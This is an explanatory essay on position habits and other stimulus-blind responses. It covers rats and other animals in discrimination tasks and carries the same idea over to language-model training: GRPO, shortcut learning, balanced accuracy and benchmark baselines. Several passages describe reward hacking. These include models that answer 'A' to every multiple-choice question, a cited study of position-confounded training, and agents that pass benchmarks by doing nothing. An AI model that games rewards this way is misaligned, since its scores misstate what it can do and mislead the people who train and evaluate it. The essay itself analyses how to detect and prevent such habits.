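# Position Habits and Other Fixed Responses That Earn Reward Without the Intended Rule, in Animals and Machine Learning

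## What a position habit is and how it can pass for learning

A position habit, or side bias, is a learner's tendency to choose the same place or side on most trials, whatever appears there. Psychologists have studied it in rats since the 1920s, and people who train language models now see something very similar when a model answers A to every multiple-choice question. Depending on how the trainer has arranged the task, a fixed response may earn half of the available reward or all of it, so no one can tell from the total alone whether the learner knows anything about the task.

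### The two-choice task

In a two-choice discrimination task, a rat faces a white card and a black card side by side. Food is always behind the white card, which the experimenter places at random on the left or the right, each half of the time. The intended rule is the relation between stimulus and correct response that the trainer wants the animal to learn, which in this task is to go to the white card wherever it is. A rat that always goes left finds food on about half the trials, even if it ignores the cards.

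Real rats often choose the same side many times in a row. *The Effect of Frustration and Uncertainty on Discrimination and Learning* (Mullins, 1974) compiles figures from earlier experiments. Of 49 rats learning to tell horizontal from vertical, 38 made at least 20 consecutive choices to one side, and the median longest run was 62. In another group, 30 of 34 rats did so, with a median longest run of 104. If a rat chose by coin toss, the probability that any given 20 consecutive choices would all go to one side would be about 1 in 524,000. Side preferences can also strengthen or reverse during training. Among 204 rats in brightness tasks, 68% of choices in the first five trials went to the side the animal later favoured, and by the thirtieth trial the figure was 89%. In another set of data, 35 of the 78 rats that formed a habit formed it on the side opposite to their preference before training.

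Going left every time is only one way of ignoring the cards. A rat may also alternate between left and right, or follow win-stay/lose-shift, returning to a side after a reward and switching after an unrewarded trial. All of these are stimulus-blind responses, meaning they ignore the current stimulus. They are orderly enough that Krechevsky, in *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, treated such patterns as "hypotheses". If the experimenter picks the white card's side at random on each trial, the last trial doesn't help predict the next, and every stimulus-blind response is rewarded half the time on average.

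The card task therefore gives the left-going rat partial reinforcement, which means that a response is rewarded only some of the times an animal makes it. The experimenter did not intend this, but experimenters sometimes use partial reinforcement on purpose. *Happy hamsters?*, a study of housing and judgement in hamsters, describes a training phase with a reinforcement ratio of 60%.

The left-going rat's choices are not under stimulus control by the cards. A stimulus controls behaviour when an animal behaves one way in its presence and another way in its absence. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats that could earn pellets only while a tone sounded pressed a lever about 30 to 40 times a minute with the tone on and 0 to 10 times a minute with it off. The same article uses "habit" in a narrower sense, for a response that persists after its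 outcome has lost its value. By that test the tone-trained rats were not acting from habit even after 66 sessions, since they pressed less once the experimenters had given them an aversion to the pellets. The term "position habit" describes only where an animal's choices go and does not imply that they would persist if the reward lost its value.

### Policy, reward and GRPO

In machine learning, a policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner takes each action in each situation, and a reward is a number that the training system assigns to what the learner did. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step to increase the expected reward. As a policy, the rat's habit gives "left" a probability of 1 whether the white card is on the left or the right. Its expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The intended rule differs only in giving "left" a probability of 0 when the white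 card is on the right.

The description applies to language models with little change. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats answering as a single-step reinforcement-learning problem in which the question is the situation, the policy produces an answer, and that answer receives one reward. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or from a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives a unit test and an exact-match check as examples of such programs. An exact-match check suits multiple-choice questions well because the program can compare the model's letter with the key.

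A widely used method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the training program draws several answers from the current policy, scores each of them, and measures each score against the group's own average. The advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If the reward depends only on the final letter, an answer that reaches the right letter by sound reasoning and one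 that reaches it by guessing therefore get equal credit.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, so the question contributes no reward-driven change to the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses a later variant, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation but still subtracts the mean, so its advantages are also zero for a uniform group. Once a model answers A on every draw, it produces only uniform groups, all correct where A is the right answer and all wrong elsewhere, and its rewards no longer change the policy. The original version of GRPO still applies a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a reference model.

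### Three cases that writers often run together

A fixed response may earn part of the reward, as it does for the rat that always goes left in the balanced task. *Indices of comparative cognition* describes a task in which two pictures appear on two screens and the correct one is on each screen half of the time, so an animal could get 50% of the total reward by always choosing the same side. To prevent this, the experimenters used correction trials, which repeated the same trial after an error until the animal chose correctly. The errors of an animal that always chooses one side are easy to see because they all fall on trials where the correct picture is on the other side.

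A fixed response may also earn all of the reward if training is confounded, meaning that a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on every trial, or nearly every trial. A shortcut is a way of choosing that earns reward in training but fails when conditions change and it no longer matches the intended rule. If the experimenter always hung the white card on the left, "go left" and "go to white" would send the rat to the same place each time. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built this situation for language models by making A the correct answer to every training question. A learner with a position habit then makes no errors for a trainer to inspect.

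In the remaining case, the learner uses a part of the stimulus that the trainer did not intend. If the food behind the white card smells, a rat may go to the smell. Its choices then follow the card from side to side, and it can score 100% while ignoring colour. Randomising the sides limits an always-left rat to half the reward, but it does not prevent this problem, because the smell moves with the food. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, as *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

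Experimenters can control for such cues if they anticipate them. In *Happy hamsters?* the animals learned that a drinker in one location held a sugar solution and a drinker in another held a bitter one. Because the hamsters might have been smelling the contents, the experimenters added trials with an empty drinker at either trained location to check that the animals were responding to place. Location was the intended rule in this experiment and odour the possible shortcut, whereas in the rats' card task location is the shortcut.

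The three cases call for different work from the trainer:

| Task | Case it addresses |
|---|---|
| Working out beforehand what each fixed response would earn | Fixed responses that earn part or all of the reward |
| Explaining why a learner settles on a fixed response | The same two, chiefly the partly rewarded one |
| Detecting a habit in the record of choices | A fixed response that earns part of the reward; under full confounding the habit and the rule leave the same record |
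| Finding out whether the learner knows the rule behind its habit | A fixed response that earns part of the reward |
| Testing with trials on which the habit and the rule disagree | Confounded training, and unintended cues once someone has guessed the cue |
| Checking language models that answer, judge or score for position preferences | Mostly partial success: the favoured slot sometimes holds the right option |
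| Breaking a habit | Fixed responses of either kind |

### Decision rules, stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its general framing of the problem. Several of the observations were older, and the paper lists earlier names for them, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Its contribution was to treat these as one phenomenon and place it in a taxonomy of decision rules, where a decision rule is any relationship between input and output that a network implements.

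The taxonomy consists of four nested sets. The widest contains all possible rules, most of which solve nothing. The second contains the rules that give correct outputs on the training data. Some of these rely on overfitting features and fail on fresh examples from the same source. The third contains the rules that also succeed on those fresh examples, called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set. The innermost set holds the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data. Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that fall outside the fourth, so they pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. one.

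Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network, which had three fully connected layers, did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures that broke the arrangement, its accuracy fell to random guessing, so it had learned to go by location. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network's design also matters. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not use this shortcut.

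The star-and-moon network followed an unintended cue. Although that cue was a location, the network did not have a position habit, because its answers changed with the picture. In the same example, Geirhos and colleagues illustrate a rule that solves nothing by imagining a model that predicts "star" whenever it detects a white pixel. Every picture contains white pixels, so this model gives a true fixed response, predicting "star" every time.

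A fixed response can therefore fall into either of two categories in the taxonomy, depending on the task. In a balanced task, "always left" is wrong on half of the training trials, so it is a non-solution, even though it earns enough food for a rat to keep doing it. In a confounded task, where the correct answer is always A, "always A" solves the training set and any test set with the same layout, so it is a shortcut. A test set split off at random from the training data will reveal the habit in the balanced task but not in the confounded one.

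Geirhos and colleagues also draw a parallel with animals, for which comparative psychologists use the term unintended cue learning. In their example, rats appeared to find their way through a complex maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision. Researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and the ability disappeared once odour was controlled for. The story is better taken as an illustration than as evidence, because the paper doesn't report the number of animals, their scores or how odour was controlled. Its source is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to one of the authors in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in November 2019.

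### How later work defines the terms

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one. Most would accept the short definition in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), which describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution but fail to generalise.

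The surveys keep the 2020 framing and connect it to the statistical idea of a spurious correlation. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts as spurious correlations that models learn and that work well on standard benchmarks but poorly in more complex tests. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* first identifies the features relevant to solving the task in the intended way, then treats any correlation between another feature and the target as spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey criticizes the definition by Ye and colleagues for leaving out correlations of exactly one. This objection is a strong one for position habits, because in a dataset where A is always correct, being in slot A is perfectly correlated with being correct.

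The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. In nature, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do. But arithmetic does not determine the order of answer options, so if A is always correct in a dataset of arithmetic questions, the correlation comes entirely from how the dataset was assembled, and the person who assembled it can remove the correlation by shuffling the options.

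*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly. In training, the spurious feature must carry information about the target that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. A task in which the white card is always on the left does not meet this definition, because the card's colour already shows where the food is and the side adds no information. Yet a rat that learned only to go left would choose wrongly once the cards changed places. The definition fits tasks in which the intended feature predicts the target imperfectly, and it should not be used to rule out a shortcut where the intended rule is exact.

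*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions, distinguishes an intended policy from a shortcut policy. The intended policy chooses actions from the instruction and the task-relevant part of the scene, while a shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. This comes closest to the usage needed for habits because it concerns what the learner's choices depend on, regardless of how well they score.

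All of these definitions depend on someone stating what the task is. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with its bird pictures. If the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

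## Working out what each habit would earn before training starts

Once the trainer has stated the intended rule, they can calculate before the first trial what each habit would earn a learner that ignored the rule. This requires only the list of correct answers in the order the learner will meet them. If the learner later scores no better than the best of these habits would, its score is not evidence that it follows the stimulus.

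### Fixed choices and base rates

Suppose a task has k options and option i is correct with probability p_i on each trial, whatever happened before. A learner that ignores the stimulus picks option i with a fixed probability q_i. Its expected reward per trial is

q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_k p_k.

If all the options are correct equally often, every p_i is 1/k and the sum is 1/k, whatever the learner's probabilities are. A stimulus-blind rat facing two balanced sides earns one half. A language model facing four balanced options earns one quarter, whether it always answers A or picks letters at random. If some options are correct more often than others, a stimulus-blind learner does best by always choosing the option most often correct, which earns that option's base rate. For example, if A is correct on 40% of four-option questions, "always A" earns 0.40, and a trainer who compares that score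 with 0.25 will credit the model with knowledge it may not have.

The list of responses should also include doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents answer customers' requests under a company's rules, checks whether the company's database ends in the right state. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower retail figure, 5 of 115 tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports this baseline for its own, newer benchmark, where an agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools passed 0 of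 397 tasks.

### Rules that follow earlier trials

Besides strict alternation and win-stay/lose-shift, a learner may alternate in pairs (left, left, right, right), choose the last correct side, or choose the side opposite the last correct one. When exactly one of two sides is correct on each trial, win-stay/lose-shift is the same as choosing the last correct side, because if a choice is unrewarded, the other side was correct.

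If a fair coin toss decides the correct side on each trial, an animal that always chooses the same side will be right half the time on average, but its score in a single session can be far from half. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, cite animal experiments with as few as 10, 20 or 30 trials in a session. Only 25% of ten-toss series contain five lefts and five rights, and in 34% one of the sides is correct at least seven times. Experimenters often count a task as learned when the animal gets 70% correct in a set number of consecutive sessions, so an animal with a side habit can reach the required score in one of those sessions by luck.

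The trainer should therefore score each rule against the actual series. An example series is L L R R R L R L L R, where each letter gives the correct side.

| Stimulus-blind response | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always left | 5 of 10 |
| Always right | 5 of 10 |
| Strict alternation, starting left | 4 of 10 |
| Strict alternation, starting right | 6 of 10 |
| Alternation in pairs, starting with two lefts | 7 of 10 |
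| Last correct side, from trial 2 | 4 of 9 |
| Opposite of the last correct side, from trial 2 | 5 of 9 |

The correct side stays the same on trials 2, 4, 5 and 9, so returning to the last correct side succeeds on those four trials, and going to the opposite side succeeds on the other five after the first. An animal that chose left twice, then right twice, and so on would be correct on 70% of trials without looking at the stimuli, even though the series looks well mixed and always choosing one side would do no better than chance.

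### Ordering the trials

The standard remedy comes from Gellermann's *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments* (1933), which set out five criteria for a series of ten trials and listed 44 series that met them. The first three criteria were all meant to produce balanced series that would not greatly encourage position habits. Jadoul and colleagues give an example of a series that fails each criterion, using A and B for the two correct responses.

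1. Each response is correct five times. In ABBAABABAA, A is correct six times, so always choosing A earns 60%.
2. Neither response is correct more than three times in a row. BAAAABBBAB contains four As together, and an animal that always chose A would get food on all four trials.
3. Each response is correct at least twice in each half of the series. AAABABBBAB is balanced overall, but always choosing A earns four of the first five rewards, early enough for a habit to form.
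4. The correct response changes no more than five times. ABABBBAABA changes six times. Gellermann was concerned that animals might pick up cues from the experimenter moving the stimuli from one side to the other. With five changes, he reasoned, the experimenter moves the stimuli about half the time and handles them without changing their sides the other half. The limit also means that going to the opposite of the last correct side earns at most 5 of 9.
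5. Strict alternation and alternation in pairs each earn about 50%. In ABBBABAAAB, strict alternation starting with A earns 80%. Gellermann included this criterion because habits of alternation were relatively common in discrimination experiments.

Gellermann's original wording of the fifth criterion required a score of 50%, which strict alternation can never produce in a balanced series of ten trials. Suppose an animal starts on the left, so it goes left on the five odd trials and right on the five even ones. If left is correct on x of the odd trials, the animal earns x rewards on those trials. Left is correct five times in all, so it is correct on 5 − x of the even trials, and right is correct on the other x. The animal therefore earns 2x rewards in total, an even number, so it can score 4 or 6 but not 5. An animal that starts on the right scores 10 − 2x, which is also even. In a balanced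 series of 12 or 20 trials, half the total is even, so a score of exactly 50% is possible.

Later users of the method therefore allow a margin. PyGellermann, Jadoul and colleagues' program for generating such series, accepts alternation scores between 40% and 60% unless the user chooses another range. The series L L R R R L R L L R passes the first four criteria but fails the fifth, because alternating in pairs would score 70%.

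### Objections to constrained series

Every constraint on the order of trials makes the next correct side a little easier to predict. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each trial, and the only other rule is that the correct side must change after three trials in a row on the same side. Half of the runs then last one trial, a quarter last two and a quarter last three, which is 1.75 trials on average. The correct side therefore changes on 1/1.75, or 57%, of trials, so an animal that always goes to the opposite of the last correct side earns reward 57% of the time, compared with an expected 50% under a plain coin toss. Experimenters create this advantage when they limit runs without also limiting changes.

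Jadoul and colleagues summarise two other criticisms from the 1960s. Lester (1966) found some of the criteria too restrictive. Fellows (1967) was concerned that a simple rule may earn only half the rewards overall but still produce several correct choices in a row, which could strengthen the rule. In the example series, an animal that alternates sides, starting on the right, is correct on trials 5, 6, 7 and 8.

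A more recent objection is that constrained trial orders may produce the side habits they were meant to prevent. In *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, Herrera and Treviño (2015) simulated a learner that had no information about the stimuli and chose between left and right from its past rewards alone. The program kept a value for each side. A reward set the chosen side's value to 1, an unrewarded choice reduced it, and the value of the other side also decayed. The probability of choosing right rose along an S-shaped curve as the right side's value increased relative to the left's, and the curve's steepness determined how strongly recent rewards affected the choice. Herrera and Treviño ran this learner on series of 100 trials, some fully random and some with no more than three repeats in a row.

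When the steepness was 3 or more, the simulated learner made more runs of one-sided choices on the constrained series, even though those series contained fewer runs to one side. (Herrera and Treviño estimated steepness values between about 8 and 14 from published data on rats, humans and monkeys.) Under some settings, the learner's reward also fell 2–3% below chance. Their explanation is that in a fully random order, a learner that keeps going left will sometimes meet five or six rights in a row and go unrewarded long enough to switch, whereas a limit of three prevents such stretches.

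The result comes entirely from a simulation, and Herrera and Treviño note that it depends on how well their equations describe real animals. Their constrained series kept only Gellermann's limit on runs and dropped his limit on changes, so the finding does not apply directly to series that satisfy all five criteria. Herrera and Treviño suggest starting with a constrained order and switching to a fully random one once the animal's choices have settled.

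Other experimenters have chosen the order of correct sides to suit the habits of their species. *An incremental training method with automated, extendable maze* describes a procedure for rodents, which tend to alternate between feeding places. The experimenters removed series with frequent changes or more than three repeats, and found that learning went best when the correct side stayed the same on 60% of transitions and changed on 40%. On such a series, an animal that goes to the opposite of the last correct side earns reward on only 40% of trials, while one that returns to the last correct side earns it on 60%. The order therefore suits animals that start out alternating, but would be a poor choice for animals that start out returning to the last correct side.

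The problem is smaller in longer sessions, because long random series come close to meeting most of the criteria by chance. PyGellermann needs 30 to 60 seconds to find a series of 100 trials, and Jadoul and colleagues consider the method less important at such lengths. They know of no agreed replacement for the method. Experimenters can also use correction trials or adaptive selection, which make the next trial depend on the animal's last choices. They then have to calculate the payoffs for that procedure rather than for a fixed list.

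### A maze with two forks in a row

When a trial involves several choices, a habit may earn the expected amount overall but do much better on some trials than on others. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Egocentrically-stable discriminative stimulus-based spatial navigation in mice*, trained mice in a double Y-maze, where a mouse passes two forks in turn to reach one of four goals. Lights on the mouse's head showed the correct turn at each fork. Reaching either outer (lateral) goal requires two turns in the same direction, while reaching either inner (medial) goal requires one turn each way.

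A mouse that turns left at both forks always reaches the same lateral goal. If the program picks the four goals equally often, this mouse takes a perfect route on 25% of trials, the same as a mouse that turns at random. A mouse that chooses left or right on each trial and turns that way twice will succeed on 50% of trials with lateral goals and 0% of trials with medial goals, which also averages 25%.

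Three of the ten mice showed no significant improvement over 30 days of training. Chun and colleagues call them untrained, although they had the same training as the rest. These mice took a perfect route on 43.7% of trials with lateral goals and 18.6% of trials with medial goals. In a second experiment, with lights on the maze walls, the five mice that failed to improve scored 45.7% and 20.7%. The difference between lateral and medial goals suggests a habit of repeating the same turn. Rodents naturally follow walls, and mice doing so would show this pattern. The first experiment alone would be weak evidence, with three animals and a p-value of 0.047, but the second group had nearly the same scores.

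The habit does not explain everything these mice did. A mouse that ignores the lights takes only one route on each run, so its success rates at the four goals must add up to 100%. The average of its lateral and medial figures therefore cannot exceed 25%, except by luck. These mice averaged 31% and 33%, so they may have made some use of the lights.

These percentages also understate how well the habit worked, because a trial ended only when the mouse found the correct goal. A mouse that took the wrong route could carry on and still get its pellet, and by following the walls it would eventually reach every goal. If a procedure allows further attempts, the trainer should work out what each habit earns per minute or per metre as well as on the first attempt.

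### When a fixed response is the best choice available

If the cue carries no information and both sides are rewarded equally often, no way of choosing earns more than another. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* (Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro, 2020) makes this point about stimuli that an animal cannot tell apart, for which keeping to one side and alternating are equally valid. A side habit on very hard trials is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In the paper's experiment with ten mice, raising the contrast of a striped pattern from 0 to 100% reduced a measure of one-sided runs by about 74%.

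If the sides pay unequally, a fixed response is the best policy. Suppose the left side is correct on 70% of trials and the right on 30%, at random, and no cue shows which. A learner that goes left with probability q earns

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which rises steadily with q. Always going left, which psychologists call maximising, earns 0.70. Probability matching means choosing each side as often as it is correct, so that q is 0.7, and it earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The learner that matches looks more responsive to the task and loses 17% of the available reward.

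Researchers have disagreed for decades about which animals match and which maximise. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reviews older literature reporting that monkeys and rats tended to maximise, while cockroaches, fish and pigeons matched. In 1971, Mackintosh, Lord and Little tested the claims about pigeons and fish with 16 pigeons and 16 goldfish, in *Visual and spatial probability learning in pigeons and goldfish*. For half of the animals, one colour was correct on 70% of trials, and for the other half, one side was. Over the last 250 of 600 trials, goldfish chose the richer option 69.5% of the time when it was a colour and 72.1% when it was a side, which is very close to matching. Pigeons chose it 93.4% and 88.4% of the time respectively, which is close to maximising and conflicts with the claim that pigeons match.

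Even the goldfish did not choose at random. When colour mattered and position did not, 68% of their errors were on each fish's preferred side. The figure was 79% for the pigeons that made enough errors to analyse. Mackintosh and colleagues then gave some of the animals 750 trials on which both options were correct equally often. A habit no longer reduced an animal's reward, and the animals kept their old biases or developed new ones. An average close to 70% can therefore hide an individual animal's position habit.

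Saldana and colleagues gave people and Guinea baboons very similar tasks, in which they chose between shapes on a screen and one shape was correct 70% of the time. By the end of 240 trials, 5 of 20 people were maximising with two shapes and 12 of 20 with three. Doubling the trials changed little, as 13 of 39 people maximised with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three. The researchers suggest that people match because they are searching for a pattern in the sequence, and that they give up when a third option makes the search harder. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* proposes instead that people keep exploring and give too much weight to recent outcomes.

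All the baboons maximised with both two and three shapes. Most stopped when the experimenters changed what happened after an error. A wrong choice now led at once to a screen showing only the correct shape, and the baboon got its food by touching it. Every way of choosing therefore earned food on every trial, though each error required an extra touch. Only 2 of 13 baboons still maximised, and most touched the same place on the screen for thousands of trials. The pigeons and goldfish could also correct their errors for food, but only after a six-second blackout. This delay may explain why the pigeons continued to favour the richer option, although the species and tasks differ in other ways too.

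Probability matching is easy to confuse with the matching law, a regularity first found in pigeons. Under the matching law, animals divide their choices so that every option has the same success rate. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) examines when this is the best policy. Matching is often best when food runs out and replenishes, because an option the animal has not visited for a while is more likely to have food. In the 70:30 task, the success rates stay at 0.7 and 0.3 however often the learner visits each side, so a learner that probability-matches does not obey the matching law.

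A fixed pattern of responses can earn a different amount when uncollected food stays available. Suppose that, before each trial, an empty left feeder refills with probability 0.7 and an empty right feeder with probability 0.3, and that food stays until the animal takes it. Always going left still earns 0.70 per trial. Repeatedly going left three times and then right once earns about 0.77, because the right feeder is full with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76 when the animal visits it, and the left feeder then has two chances to refill before the next visit. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* found that fruit flies obey the matching law in a task where rewards at two odours accumulated in this way. Their behaviour is not evidence that flies would choose poorly under fixed odds.

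All this assumes the learner knows which option is richer. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports simulations of 9,000 decision settings in which dividing choices in proportion to each option's worth gained 90.2% of the possible reward after a single look at each option. A maximiser needed at least 16 looks on average to do as well. Spreading choices may therefore be sensible early in training, even when one fixed response will eventually earn the most.

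### Classifiers that always name the commonest class

The arithmetic of the richer side also applies to a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. If 70% of the items belong to one class, always naming that class is correct 70% of the time. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, discuss this problem for judges, meaning models or people who decide whether another model's response has some property, such as breaking a safety rule. In one example, two judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Always answering "no violation" would have been more accurate than either judge.

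| Judge | Violations caught, of 83 | Harmless responses passed, of 917 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 784 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 848 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Always "no violation" | 0 | 917 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class, where recall is the proportion of a class's items that the classifier classifies correctly. The constant judge has a recall of 0 for violations and 1 for harmless responses, which average to 0.5. Any judge that ignores the response and answers "violation" with a fixed probability q has expected recalls of q and 1 − q, which also average to 0.5. With k classes, the average is 1/k. Balanced accuracy gives the classes equal weight at scoring, much as an experimenter does beforehand by making each side correct equally often.

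The choice of measure also affects which of the real judges looks better. Judge B, which misses 36 of the 83 violations, has higher accuracy, while Judge A, which misses 20, has higher balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated comparisons by Collot and colleagues, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking other models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy.

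Reporting balanced accuracy does not change what the learner earns. If training pays one unit for each correct answer on these 1,000 responses, always answering "no violation" still earns an average of 0.917 units per answer. Balanced accuracy also does not detect rules that depend on earlier trials. In the series L L R R R L R L L R, an animal that alternates sides, starting on the right, is correct on three of the five left trials and three of the five right trials, so its balanced accuracy is 0.60.

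If A is the correct answer to every question, recall can't be calculated for the other letters. If A is correct on 95 of 100 four-option questions and each other letter is correct on at least one, always answering A gives an accuracy of 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 0.25. However, three of the four recalls averaged to get 0.25 are based on only five questions in total.

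## Why a learner settles on a fixed response

In a balanced task, every pattern of responding that ignores the stimulus earns the same reward on average. A learner that ignores the stimulus therefore earns as much by always choosing one side as by varying its choices, but this does not explain why it settles on one side. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have each proposed mechanisms. These are mostly compatible, and more than one may operate in the same animal or model.

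### Reward strengthens whatever the learner just did

A learner that does not yet know the rule cannot tell which feature of a successful choice earned the reward. If a rat goes left, towards the white card, and finds food, the food may strengthen "go left" as well as "go to white".

Suppose a rat begins with a slight preference and goes left on 60% of trials. Half of its choices on each side are rewarded, so in 100 trials it collects about 30 rewards on the left and 20 on the right. If each reward strengthens the tendency to repeat a choice by the same amount, the tendency to go left grows more, even though both choices are equally likely to be rewarded.

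Whether the preference then grows depends on how the rat turns these strengths into choices. If it chooses in proportion to them, its rewards keep splitting 60 to 40 between left and right, and the preference changes only by chance. If it favours the stronger side more than proportionally, the resulting rewards strengthen the preference further. For example, a rat that chose in proportion to the squares of the strengths would go left on 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of trials, and its next rewards would split 69 to 31.

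A learner that tracks the average reward per visit has less reason to form a habit, because the averages for left and right both approach one half. But if its first few visits to the right all fail, it will avoid the right and miss the successes that would correct its estimate.

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained mice to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern, and compared several models of the side biases that appeared in the first days. The biases probably came from a combination of chance differences in reward between the two sides and an initial preference such as handedness. Poor sight on one side was an unlikely cause, since the animals' pupils and licking responded similarly to left and right patterns in those days.

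Reward does not seem to erase the initial preference. Treviño and colleagues rewarded eight mice for two days for choosing the side they had not preferred. The mice changed their choices but soon returned to their earlier pattern once the unequal rewards stopped.

Intermittent reward can also help maintain a habit. A rat that has found food on the left half the time, at random, has already met many runs of failure. Any three left choices in a row have a 1 in 8 chance of all failing, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that anything has changed. A rat that has always found food there has better reason to change when the food stops. Reward may not even be necessary, since the psychologist Norman Maier argued that frustration alone could make a response fixed.

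### Rats that change sides after a loss

*The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* (Gruber and Thapa, 2016) describes a response pattern that rats keep even though it loses them food. They should eventually drop it if rewards and failures simply adjusted the value of each side. In the task, a rat poked its nose into a central port and then ran past a barrier to one of two feeders, with no stimulus to indicate which one held the reward. A computer program looked for patterns in the rat's earlier choices and rewards, and when it found one, it put the sugar solution in the feeder the rat was less likely to visit. A rat could expect a reward on at most 50% of trials, by choosing at random.

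Across 44,898 trials, 98 rats switched feeders after 68.8% of their unrewarded choices. They found the solution on 46.0% of trials, so being predictable lowered that rate by about four percentage points. After a reward, they returned to the same feeder 51.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

Gruber and Thapa also followed 17 rats through training. Most were already switching after losses in their second session in the box, when each feeder gave a reward half the time, whatever the rats did. The frequency of switching did not change in later sessions. Returning to the same feeder after a reward was initially less common than chance and increased with training, as one would expect of a learned response.

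Two further results suggest that switching does not come from the rat gradually learning to value the feeder less. Two losses in a row at the same feeder made rats no more likely to leave than a single loss did. The tendency to switch after a loss also faded to chance within about seven seconds. When a longer barrier slowed the rats between trials, they switched less and earned more reward. Gruber and Thapa conclude that switching after a loss is a "choice reflex" that works alongside reward learning.

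This reflex is also stimulus-blind, but it works against a position habit, because a rat that always switches after a loss can't stay on one side. The time between trials may therefore affect which stimulus-blind response appears. A few of the 17 rats, however, began with a strong side bias and tended to stay on that side after both losses and wins, so their habit must have outweighed the reflex. The result is limited because neither feeder was better in the long run. Gruber and Thapa expect that a lasting difference in reward would engage other learning and override the reflex.

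### The cost of using the stimulus

A learner may also neglect the stimulus because using it takes memory and attention. The theory of policy compression measures this cost. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define policy complexity as the mutual information between states and actions. A state is the situation the learner faces, which in a discrimination task is the stimulus. In bits, the complexity is

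I(S;A) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a P(a|s) log₂[P(a|s) / P(a)],

where P(s) is the probability of stimulus s, P(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a when s appears, and P(a) is the overall probability of choosing a. If a learner chooses with the same probabilities whatever appears, P(a|s) equals P(a), every logarithm is zero and so is the complexity. This is true of always going left and of tossing a coin.

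Suppose the learner wants as much reward as possible but can't exceed some limit on complexity. Its best policy then has the form

P(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s,a) + log P(a)],
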